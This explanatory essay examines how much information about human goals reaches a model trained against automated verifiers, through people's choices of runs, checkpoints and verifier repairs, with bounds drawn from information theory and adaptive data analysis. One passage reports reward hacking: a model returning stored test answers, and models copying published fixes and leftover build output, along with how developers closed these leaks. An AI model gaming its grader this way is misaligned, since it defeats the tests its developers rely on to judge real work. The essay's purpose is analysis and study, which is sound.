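# Human choices around automated AI training: selecting runs and checkpoints, repairing verifiers, and how much these reveal about human goals

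## What people still decide when a program does the grading

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at problems. The system, called a model, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For chat assistants, the score has usually come from a second model that imitates human ratings. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without ratings, because a program can compare an answer with the known result or run the code to see whether it works. Such a program is called a verifier, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

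When a program does the grading, people still pick the problems, write the verifier, stop runs that go wrong, and choose which saved version of the model to keep. Each of these choices may carry information about what those people want into the finished model, and information theory provides a unit, the bit, for measuring how much.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

*ReSyn* (2026) summarizes the training cycle. The training procedure draws a question Q, and the model writes several answers, a₁ to a_G. The verifier V returns a reward for each, rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the passing answers more likely, and draws another question.

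Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used version of the update, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 come out at +1, −1, +1, −1, so the first and third become more likely and the other two less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every figure is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

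This cycle is the inner loop, and it can repeat for days with no person involved. A run is one execution of the procedure from start to stop. The first such run for the smaller reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, took about 15 days. A run uses many random draws to order the questions and choose the model's words, and one starting number, the seed, determines them all. The procedure also periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. The outer loop is a slower cycle in which people look at results and then select, stop, change or restart the inner loop.

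Real systems often mix the two kinds of score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human approval. Olmo 3's training used tests for code and a language model as judge for general chat. In such systems, an imitation of human taste helps score every attempt. When the verifier only runs tests or checks proofs, the scoring includes no such imitation, so it is worth measuring the outer loop of human choices separately.

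### One system from first run to release

Suppose a small company trains a model to write short programs from descriptions. One description is of a function that returns the number of days between two dates. The verifier runs the function on twenty pairs of dates and compares the results with the right answers. The company needs such programs for its payroll, though payroll appears in neither the descriptions nor the tests.

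The engineer in charge first chooses tasks from a long list of problems that shows how often the model already solves each one. She excludes problems that the model always or never solves, because it learns nothing when all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about this kind of training, puts the useful range at roughly 20 to 80 percent success. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the developers sampled eight attempts per problem and dropped any problem with a pass rate above 62.5 percent. Somebody also has to decide how many problems should concern dates and how many should concern text. The training procedure then receives the chosen problems as a file.

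The developer also writes the verifier and decides, for example, whether a program that passes nineteen of twenty tests earns 0.95 or nothing. The Olmo 3 developers experimented with both. Either way, passing the tests only approximates being correct. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that for larger programming tasks, developers usually take a real repair from a public code repository, restore the code to its state before the repair, and use tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

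Once the run has started, the engineer monitors it. Verma recommends tracking the variety of the model's outputs, the average and spread of the reward, the distance from the starting model, the size of the parameter updates and the rate of malformed outputs. Verma says most failing runs show trouble in these measurements 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. If the outputs have become nearly identical at step 90, for example, the engineer might stop the run, halve the size of the parameter updates and restart from the checkpoint at step 60.

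The second run looks so good that she becomes suspicious. She reads some of the programs and finds one that looks up its input in the test file and returns the stored answer instead of computing it. This is an exploit, a way of earning a high score without doing the intended task. To stop the verifier from rewarding it, she writes a patch that moves the test file out of the programs' reach and generates new dates for each grading. Real cases have been more serious than this invented one. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models took published repairs from a project's version history and copied finished code from leftover build folders. The developers deleted the history and the leftovers and protected the test files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) went further, using a separate AI agent to search for leaks. The developers closed the leaks it found and ran it again until it found none.

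With the patch in place, the engineer launches the same recipe under four seeds, because results can vary widely between them. When Mao and colleagues trained one starting checkpoint on arithmetic problems with correct grading and four different seeds, accuracy after 500 steps ranged from 61.5 to 90.5 percent. The last checkpoint of a run may not be its best, either. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learning to write programs with machine-checkable proofs kept improving on its training problems, but this performance diverged from its performance on the validation problems. The engineer therefore compares checkpoints on a held-out evaluation, a test whose results do not update the parameters during training. She then reads a few dozen programs from the two best candidates and keeps seed 3 at step 400.

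The engineer's manager decides whether to release the model, based on a page of results and an afternoon of trying it out. Verma recommends that he set his conditions before the run, including a gain over the starting model larger than chance variation can explain, measured on at least 500 held-out examples, and no more than about 5 percent malformed outputs. He approves the release; if he had refused, the engineer would have gone back for another round.

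At every one of these points the person takes in far more than the person gives out. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, write this down as a formula. They built a group of AI agents that supervises a training run the way a human researcher would, within objectives, data sources and a budget that people still control, and they express the k-th decision as

a_k = F(E_k, H_k),

where E_k is the evidence at hand, H_k the record of earlier training and interventions, and a_k the action. There are three kinds of action: leave the run alone, change a setting while it continues, or stop and resume from a checkpoint with some modification. The state of training just after a decision then depends on the state just before it and on a_k. The evidence appears nowhere in that second step. The engineer may have read programs for a week, and may have preferred seed 3 because its style reminded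 her of a colleague she trusts, but what reaches the system is "seed 3, step 400". A patch can say more than that, being a piece of code of any length, yet it too arrives without the reasons behind it.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A fair coin lies under a cup. Learning which side is up answers one yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, and the amount of information in that answer is one bit. If the coin is bent so that it lands heads nine times in ten, the answer is worth less on average, because a guess of "heads" was already good. Entropy measures this average uncertainty. For a quantity X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

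H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which gives 1 bit for the fair coin and about 0.47 bits for the bent one. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions suffice to single one out.

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

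A friend looks under the cup at the fair coin and calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the call carries 0.53 bits. If the friend ignores the coin and calls at random, the call carries no information about it.

Now suppose the choice depends on what the company wants instead of on a coin. The company wants either readable programs or fast ones, and an outsider considers both equally likely. Two checkpoints are left, one that writes each kind of program, and the engineer keeps the one that suits the company. The outsider who examines the released model learns 1 bit about what the company wants. If the engineer misjudges the checkpoints one time in ten, the outsider learns 0.53 bits.

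### The question, stated exactly

Let G be what people want and M the finished model. G has to be a variable for the question to make sense: the people might have wanted something else, and the mutual information between G and M measures how far the finished model would reveal the difference. Some of that information was there before the outer loop began to turn. Write W for everything in place before anyone saw a result, which includes the starting parameters, the first set of tasks, the first verifier and any rules for later decisions. Then

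I(G; W, M) = I(G; W) + I(G; M | W).

The quantity at issue is the second term on the right, the number of bits about human goals that the finished model reveals beyond what the starting setup already revealed. The engineer's first choice of tasks and her first verifier belong to the first term, and her patch, her restart and her choice of seed 3 belong to the second.

Since people influence training after that point only by acting, their actions cap this term. Write A for the full list of later actions and U for the random draws of training, and assume that the draws have nothing to do with what people want. It follows that

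I(G; M | W) ≤ I(G; A | W, U).

The model cannot reveal more about G than the actions would reveal to an observer who knew the starting setup and the random outcomes. For choosing one run out of several, Mao and colleagues prove a limit that depends only on the number of candidates.

The inequality implies that if the engineer had committed in advance to keeping whichever checkpoint scored highest on the held-out evaluation, her choice would add zero bits about G, because the observer could work it out without knowing anything more about the company. All the information would be in the rule, and so in W. People add bits during the outer loop when they use judgement that the setup did not already fix, as when they read programs and prefer some to others, or decide that a certain trick is cheating.

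### Task, goal and approval

This process carries three kinds of information, which are easily confused. Information about the task concerns what makes an answer correct. For example, leap years have a 29 February, and the model is trained on that fact every time a program miscounts the days and the verifier scores it zero. The inner loop can supply enormous amounts of this information. Information about human goals concerns why anyone wanted the programs. The company wants its staff paid correctly, and it wants code that the next engineer can maintain. Information about approval concerns what looks good to the people who check the work, with the time and attention they have. The manager, for example, likes neat comments and a confident explanation.

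In 2019, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant distinguished people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as a person's yes or no to a description of an outcome. They use "human model" to mean any representation inside an AI system of what people want, approve of or believe. In their usage, a human model captures the evaluation procedures. It has to be built from evidence people provide, which is mostly evidence of approval.

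The same is true of the outer loop. People make its decisions based on what seems good to them at the time, so those decisions directly convey what people approved of, and convey their goals only as far as approval tracks those goals. In the example of the two checkpoints, the choice of an engineer who errs one time in ten conveys a full bit about what she approved but only 0.53 bits about what the company wanted. The other 0.47 bits reflect her errors, which also shape the model.

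A model can also carry information about people without containing a model of them. The checkpoint that writes readable programs reveals a bit about the company to an outsider who knows how it was chosen, even if nothing inside it represents the company, readers, or anyone else. Mutual information measures only how much information the system carries, whatever form that information takes inside it.

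### Why it matters for a system without a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on powerful AI systems that work without human models, mainly because human models can make audits less informative. They imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. People test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible. If the system knows about transport and little about people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. A system that also models the people judging it may have produced a design that appeals to them. The more a design can look good without being good, the weaker the evidence from inspecting it. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the people who audit them.

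They also worry about simple programming errors. If a bug inverted a system's objective, they would rather the objective concerned puzzles than human preferences. A good psychological model of people would also make it much easier for the system to deceive people.

A developer persuaded by this might restrict a system to theorems and code, grade it with a proof checker, and keep human ratings out of training altogether. People would still repeatedly reject and debug the system. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this and argue that it exerts a weaker pressure of the same kind as human ratings. Whether that pressure undermines the isolation depends on its size, which they do not estimate.

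How much these choices add to a system's information about people also depends on what the system contained at the start. Olmo 3 and most other models that developers now train against verifiers first learned to predict human-written text, so the model already contains a lot of information about people, and an engineer's few choices add little. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system that learns inside a computer-generated world to be much less likely to contain models of humans. If a system starts from random parameters and trains only on formal problems, the choices people make during training could be a large share of all the information it ever receives about them. The problems supply some of the rest, since, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer.

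## How much information one choice among candidates can carry

When the engineer kept seed 3 at step 400, she chose one item from a list, and anyone with the list needs only the item's position to know her choice. The length of the list therefore limits how much her choice can reveal about her reasons. Mao and colleagues prove this in three short steps.

### The limit for one choice

Write C for a list of N finished candidates, K for the position of the one a person picks, and C_K for the model that survives. Write G for whatever guides the pick. For Mao and colleagues it is the program that decides which answers are correct, but the proof works for any G, including what a company wants:

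I(G; C_K | C) ≤ I(G; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N.

The "| C" in each term means that the observer has already seen the whole list.

The first inequality holds because, for such an observer, the position K determines which model survives, so the model cannot reveal anything about G that K does not. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that nothing computed from a message can carry more information about the message's source than the message itself. The model may reveal less than K if two entries on the list are exact copies, because the observer cannot tell which of them the person picked.

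The second inequality comes from expanding the mutual information as I(G; K | C) = H(K | C) − H(K | C, G). The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew exactly what the person wanted, and it comes from slips, whims and coin tosses. This second term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most H(K | C).

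For the third, a quantity with N possible values has its highest entropy, log₂ N, when all N are equally likely. With eight runs to choose from, the limit is 3 bits.

This limit holds only if the candidates exist before the person chooses. If the engineer wrote one of them by hand, she could put any amount of information about the company into it, and the length of the list would no longer limit her. N also has to count every outcome open to her. If she may reject all eight runs, she has nine options and the limit rises to 3.2 bits. The number of decisions leading to an outcome doesn't matter. If she watches a single run and decides at each of its 20 checkpoints whether to stop there, the run can still end at only 20 checkpoints, so her decisions together carry at most 4.3 bits.

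An outsider usually sees the released model and none of the rejected ones. The same limit applies, provided that the list as a whole contains no news about G. Given the starting setup W, it contains none, because the inner loop builds the candidates from W and random draws alone. The chain rule splits the information in two things into the information in the first plus whatever the second adds. It gives

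I(G; C_K | W) ≤ I(G; C | W) + I(G; C_K | C, W) ≤ 0 + log₂ N.

### Several rounds

A developer who restarts training from the checkpoint she kept will get a new list and choose again. Write K_t for her pick in round t, N_t for the length of that round's list, and U, as before, for the random draws of training. By the chain rule, the information in R picks is a sum with one term per round, and each term counts only what that pick adds to the earlier ones:

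I(G; K₁, …, K_R | W, U) = Σ I(G; K_t | K₁, …, K_{t−1}, W, U) ≤ Σ log₂ N_t.

An observer who knows the setup, the draws and the earlier picks can work out which models are on the list in round t, so the limit for one choice applies to every term.

Suppose the company trains eight runs at a time and saves 20 checkpoints from each. The engineer then has 160 candidates, and her pick carries at most log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits. If she starts eight new runs from the checkpoint she picked, and continues this way for five rounds in total, her picks carry at most 36.6 bits. There are about 105 billion possible sequences of five picks, but 36.6 bits is less than the 40 bits used to store five typed characters in a plain text file.

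Adding rounds raises the limit much faster than adding candidates. Doubling the list from 160 to 320 adds one bit, while another round of 160 adds 7.3 bits. If the engineer had trained the same 800 checkpoints as one large batch and chosen once, her pick could have carried at most 9.6 bits.

Both figures are small compared with the information the verifier supplies. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, a run consists of 500 updates with four attempts each. The verifier therefore gives 2,000 pass-or-fail verdicts per run, which can carry up to 2,000 bits about the task when the rewards are correct.

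*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a reward would have to carry an impractically large number of bits to produce safe behaviour. It treats the reward a designer gives an agent as a message about the reward the designer has in mind, and uses the mutual information between the two as a lower bound on the message's length. If this is right, a few dozen bits from selecting among candidates fall far short of specifying what people want, though they could still reveal particular things about it.

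All of this applies to choices from a list. A developer who also rewrites the verifier or changes the settings between rounds adds information that the size of the list does not limit. Measuring that information requires the description length of the whole training recipe.

### Why the real figure is lower

Twenty checkpoints from one run may amount to far fewer than 20 options. Suppose the engineer can distinguish only an early, a middle and a late stage of each run. Her pick within a stage is then arbitrary, so it adds the same amount to H(K | C) and H(K | C, G), and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. She is effectively choosing among 24 kinds of model, so her choice can carry at most 4.6 bits.

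*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) documents a related effect for image classifiers, which at the time were so similar that researchers could reuse a test set for longer before the results became misleading. The choice between similar models can still matter, because two models that are 85 percent similar can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points.

How much a choice reveals also depends on the basis for it. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studies an analyst who looks at many results and reports the most interesting one, and measures how much that pick depends on noise in the data. The paper shows that a pick can reveal no more about something than the criterion behind it does, and the same mathematics applies to an engineer's pick and her goals. If she keeps whichever checkpoint is cheapest to run, her pick reveals no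 more about the company's wishes than the running costs do, and those follow from the setup and the random draws. A rule to keep the highest benchmark score, fixed in advance, also adds nothing beyond the setup and the draws. If she decides which of four benchmarks to trust only after seeing the results, at most four checkpoints can win, so her pick carries at most 2 bits, even with 160 checkpoints on the list.

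She might instead find ten of the 160 good enough and pick one of them at random. Russo and Zou calculate that a random pick from the top m₀ of m candidates carries log(m/m₀) of information, which here is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

Part of the information in the pick is about noise in the scores, because the engineer partly selects for luck when she keeps the highest scorer. Russo and Zou prove that the winner's score overstates its true quality on average by at most σ√(2I), where σ describes the noise in one score and I is the information that the pick carries about the noise, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For the best of 160 checkpoints on a 500-question test, the bound is about 7 percentage points.

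A choice carries little information when its outcome is nearly certain. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, of which 999 were equally good and one was better. As they raised the better candidate's lead from one to four standard deviations of the noise, it won more often and the entropy of the choice fell. Similarly, if a checkpoint would suit any company, an engineer who keeps it reveals almost nothing about what this company wants.

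In the company's actual release, the engineer read programs only from the two best candidates. If a rule fixed in advance had produced those two, her reading would have added at most 1 bit. The manager also had two options, to approve or refuse. If an outsider would have expected him to approve nine times in ten, his decision carries at most 0.47 bits.

Finally, people misjudge. Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a judge who errs at random with probability e. The judge's answer carries

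1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

A judge who is right 80 percent of the time conveys 0.28 bits, so being wrong one time in five loses nearly three quarters of the information. At 70 percent accuracy the judge conveys 0.12 bits, and at 60 percent only 0.03.

The loss is just as severe with a longer list. In this example, exactly one of eight runs suits the company, and the engineer looks for it with a knockout tournament, comparing two runs at a time. She recognises the suitable run in 80 percent of the comparisons that include it, and picks at random between two unsuitable ones. The suitable run must win three comparisons, which happens 51 percent of the time. Her final pick carries about 0.64 bits out of a possible 3.

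Researchers can measure this kind of reliability when a final score shows who was right. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 different collections of text and recorded how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would give better results at the largest size, one billion parameters. The computing power needed to reach a given accuracy depended heavily on the task. An engineer's judgment of what her company wants is harder to check, because no larger experiment will reveal the right answer.

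### Small amounts of information and large gains

Mao and colleagues state that their limit counts only the position of the winner, so publishing full scores can pass on much more information. A score on 200 questions has 201 possible values and can carry up to 7.7 bits. Sixteen such scores can carry up to 122 bits, compared with 4 bits for the position of the best run.

The limit also excludes developers' earlier choices about how to train. For one of their studies, the same researchers first ran an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs covering 34 configurations and used the results to help choose the settings. Picking one of 34 configurations can carry another 5.1 bits.

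The third omission is the size of the improvement. A single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a useless one, and the experiments with random rewards come close to that. In those experiments, a fair coin decided whether each answer earned a reward. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, because using a different answer checker would not change the distribution of training runs. Any ability the trained models have to answer correctly therefore did not come from information in the rewards.

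The researchers used two checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. One came from the end of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a broad range of text. The other came from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data. The researchers had the earlier checkpoint answer arithmetic problems, assigned rewards to the answers by coin flip, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times, with new answers and rewards each time.

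The later checkpoint started at 13.5 percent accuracy on 200 held-out problems and gained 4.5 points on average across 16 runs, but the results varied widely. Nine runs ended below their starting point, six of them at 5 percent or less, and the best ended at 80.0 percent. The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5 percent, and none of its runs finished above 9.5 percent with the same answers and rewards.

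A person who keeps the best of the later checkpoint's 16 runs passes on at most 4 bits about which answers are correct. Apart from the earlier choice of settings, this procedure adds no other information about correctness, yet the chosen run reaches 80 percent while the average run reaches 18 percent. The ability to do arithmetic must have come from somewhere else. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities that the checkpoint already had but did not fully use, and that a small change in the parameters can bring out.

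Part of the gain may come from a change in how the model presents its answers. The scoring program accepted numbers in several formats. If it found none of these, it took the last number in the response, which could belong to a new problem that the model had invented after solving the first. When the researchers instead cut off each response where a new problem began, the later checkpoint still improved, from 14.5 to 38.4 percent on average, but the earlier one fell from 41.5 to 28.8 percent. When they required the exact format they had asked for, the later checkpoint's average accuracy dropped from 7.0 to 2.6 percent. The large spread between runs is real, but the scores do not directly measure skill at arithmetic.

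Choosing among checkpoints as well as runs can make a large difference. In a companion set of 16 runs, the later checkpoint trained on its own answers, and the best run finished at 57.0 percent. Each run had five scheduled evaluations, and at one of them a checkpoint had reached 84.0 percent before further training undid the improvement. Someone free to keep any of those 80 checkpoints could have scored 27 points higher. That choice could carry at most 6.3 bits, compared with 4 for a choice among the 16 runs.

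The same number of bits can also yield almost no improvement. In another experiment, the models trained on answers they generated during training, again with random rewards and eight runs per checkpoint. Starting from the checkpoint that scored 13.5 percent, the best of eight runs reached 77.5 percent, a gain of 64 points. Starting from a checkpoint slightly later in the same phase of training, which scored 19.0 percent, the best of eight reached 20.0 percent, a gain of 1 point. Choosing the best run carries at most 3 bits in both cases.

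A choice of starting point can have similarly large consequences when the rewards are correct. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5 percent on the arithmetic problems, one after 462 billion words and word fragments of training text and the other after 839 billion. They trained each four times with correct rewards. The best run from the first checkpoint reached 8.5 percent, and the best from the second 55.0 percent. Choosing between the two checkpoints takes one bit, but the score a developer would normally consult can't guide the choice because it is the same for both. The second checkpoint did better in every matched pair, though with only four runs each, the typical size of the difference is uncertain.

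### How far selection shifts a distribution

Language model researchers use a related formula for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring program ranks them, and the user receives the top one. The answers users receive therefore follow a different distribution from the answers the model writes. Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability and averages it over the selected answers.

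To calculate it, let u be the share of all possible answers that rank below a given answer. For an answer drawn at random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, high values become likelier, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, and so

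D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats. In bits, it is 2.65 for the best of 16 candidates and 5.89 for the best of 160, compared with 4 and 7.3 for log₂ N.

This formula is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof and showed that equality holds when scores vary continuously and each score belongs to a single answer. The formula can be far too high when there are few distinct outcomes. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The shift never exceeds 1 bit, however many samples the scoring program ranks, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula can likewise be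 far too high for a developer whose runs all finish as one of two kinds of model.

Runs from different seeds are independent draws from one training recipe, so the formula applies to them too, and it gives a tighter limit for the outsider who sees only the released model. Mutual information equals the average divergence between the distribution of released models under a particular goal and their distribution over all goals. Replacing the distribution over all goals with that of an unselected run can only increase this average. If each goal ranks the runs and the top-ranked run is released, the outsider learns at most 2.65 bits from a choice among 16 runs. Only someone who has also seen the 15 rejected runs can learn the full 4 bits. Checkpoints from one run are not independent of each other, so the limit for the engineer's 160 candidates is still 7.3 bits.

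Unlike log₂ N, the divergence can also limit how much selection improves the score. Mroueh proves that the expected gain is at most

√(2σ²(ln n − (n − 1)/n)),

where σ measures how widely the scores spread, as long as extreme scores are no more common than a normal distribution with that spread would allow. Among identical candidates σ is zero, and no amount of choosing helps.

In the experiment with 16 runs and random rewards, the final accuracies had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If σ is set to that value, the expected gain over the average run is at most 40 points. The best run was 62 points above the average. A single set of 16 can exceed an expected value by chance, but these scores were also very skewed, with twelve runs ending below 20 percent and one at 80. Because the upper tail is so long, the bound requires a σ larger than the standard deviation, which makes it looser.

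This gain is in whatever score decides the selection. Mroueh shows that the gain in what people actually want is smaller when the score overestimates the quality of the selected answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that a softened version of best-of-N, which does not always pick the top scorer, reduces the damage from optimizing for a flawed score, most of all when the score is a poor guide to quality.

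## How much information a whole history of design choices carries

The log₂ N limit does not apply when an engineer changes the settings or the verifier between rounds. After a few months of such changes, nobody could list all the recipes she might have arrived at. Statisticians had the same problem with test sets that developers reuse. In the field of adaptive data analysis, they measure how much information passes into a model through an open-ended series of redesigns.

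### How a test score gets into the next model

A test score is trustworthy when the model is independent of the test questions. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains how developers lose this independence without training on the test. A team submits a model, sees its score and changes the model in response. The new model then depends on the particular questions in the test. As the team repeats this, the score can keep rising while performance on fresh questions stays the same.

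Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, summarize how far test scores can stray from true accuracy as a developer tests more models. If she designs t models before seeing any score and then tests them all on N questions, the largest gap is on the order of √(log t / N). If she sees each score before designing the next model, the gap can reach the order of √(t/N). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, the largest gap is about 3 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second.

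The leak can even create apparent skill where there is nothing to learn. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. They used half of the examples for training and kept the other half as a holdout, a test set for checking results. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training set, and used only those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout. A classifier built from 500 selected numbers scored over 63 percent on the holdout.

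### Short descriptions and max-information

Dwork and colleagues describe a project as a series of steps, each of which may use the test set and the results of all earlier steps. Suppose that a step would go wrong on at most a fraction β of possible test sets if the earlier results were fixed in advance. In reality those results depend on the test set. But if k bits suffice to describe them, there are at most 2^k versions of what the step could receive, and the chance that it goes wrong is at most

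2^k · β.

By a standard inequality, a model designed without seeing a 10,000-question test has less than a 4 in 10²² chance of scoring more than 5 points away from its true accuracy. If the developer has received 40 bits of feedback from the test, the upper limit on that chance rises to about 4 in 10 billion, which is still negligible. At 72 bits the limit exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Doubling the number of questions roughly doubles how many bits of feedback the developer can receive before the limit reaches 1.

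The argument depends only on what the developer could have learned from the test, not on how she thinks or which redesigns she considers.

To combine this guarantee with others, Dwork and colleagues introduce max-information. For a test set S and a result Y, it is

I∞(S; Y) = log₂ max P(S = s | Y = y) / P(S = s),

where the maximum runs over all test sets s and results y. It measures the largest factor by which any result could raise the probability of any particular test set. If it is k bits, then using a result that depends on the test set makes any error at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. Max-information also adds up. A step worth k₁ bits followed by a step worth k₂ is worth at most k₁ + k₂, even if the person designs the second step after seeing the outcome of the first.

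Mutual information gives no such protection because it is an average. A procedure that reveals nothing 19 times out of 20 and 140 bits the other time still averages 7 bits. If an error would have probability 2⁻⁷⁰ under independence, its probability with 7 bits of max-information is at most 2⁻⁶³. Dwork and colleagues calculate that with 7 bits of mutual information, it can be as high as 5 percent.

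This also matters for the engineer's choices, because a history can occasionally reveal a great deal even when the average is low. For choices from a list, though, the risk is small. Dwork and colleagues prove that a result with N possible values has max-information of at most log₂(N/β), except on a set of outcomes with probability β. For a pick from 160 checkpoints and a β of one in a thousand, the bound is 17.3 bits.

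### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the developer and the holdout and limits what she learns from it. She has full access to the training set. For each model she wants to check, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
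3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The developer could have computed that number herself, so she learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single holdout example has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. The number of checks the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of models that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout, but its answers could be off by up to 4 points.

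The method protects only developers who adopt it in advance. An engineer who reads a few dozen programs sees the evidence without this filter, and most published models come from researchers who looked at their test scores directly.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang wanted an estimate that works after the fact, for a model with an unknown history. They imagine an expert, Rip van Winkle, who falls asleep when the test set is created. He is informed, because he knows everything humanity knew up to then, and unbiased, because he knows nothing discovered since. When he wakes, a researcher sends him a message explaining how to reproduce a new model's result from the public training data. The model's description length is the number of bits in the shortest message that lets him do this.

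The message can leave out the model's millions of parameters. The expert starts training from his own random numbers and ends up with different parameters, and the message is sufficient if most such starts lead to similar performance. But the message must explain any technique that researchers discovered after the test set was created, because the technique may have become popular for raising scores on that test.

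Since the expert knows nothing about the test questions, everything that his model owes to them has come through the message. With at most 2^k messages of k bits, the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues applies again. In Arora and Zhang's version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)(k + log₂(C/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of test images and C the longest message allowed. The quantity p is the value of the whole right-hand side, so they solve the equation for it. The number of models that anyone tried along the way appears nowhere.

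Arora and Zhang applied the method to two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier makes an error when the right category is not among its five best guesses. They used a test set of 50,000 images and set C to 5,000 bits and δ to 5 percent.

Their messages consist of terse English, equations and diagrams of the network. They turn each equation into a graph and count the bits needed to list its nodes and connections. Describing batch normalization this way takes about 100 bits. Researchers invented this technique, which rescales signals inside a network, after the test set was created. For English they tried two methods. One counts 1 bit per character, because English text is predictable enough that good compression gets close to this figure. The other counts 10 bits per word, enough to pick one word from a vocabulary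 of 875, the size of the approved list of general words in a simplified English for aircraft maintenance manuals.

The length also depends on whether the expert knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Both classifiers take parts of their training and testing procedures from it. AlexNet's designers developed it on the 2010 data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began. If their methods did not depend on the 2012 test, the expert is allowed to know them already.

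| Model and test error | English counted by | Bits, AlexNet known | True error at most | Bits, AlexNet unknown | True error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 4.49% | character | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152, 4.49% | word | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264, 5.29% | character | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264, 5.29% | word | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

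Even the longest of these messages, at 1,032 bits, would fit into 129 characters of plain text. The limits on the error are loose, up to twice the measured figure, but Arora and Zhang report that earlier methods gave no useful limit. In a blog post, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, they warn against treating the numbers as too precise, since another way of coding might give a gap of 6 or 7 points where they found 5. The table shows that the messages are 42 to 54 percent shorter when the expert knows AlexNet.

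### How much reuse has inflated scores

In practice, heavy reuse has done much less harm than the worst case allows. In 2019, researchers built a new ImageNet test set and found that models' errors were as much as 10 to 15 percent higher than on the old one. But Arora and Zhang point out that models older than ImageNet, which nobody could have fitted to its test, suffered a comparable drop, so the new images were probably harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public rankings, which participants could consult throughout a contest, with final rankings on data used only once. Across more than one hundred contests on the Kaggle platform, it found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

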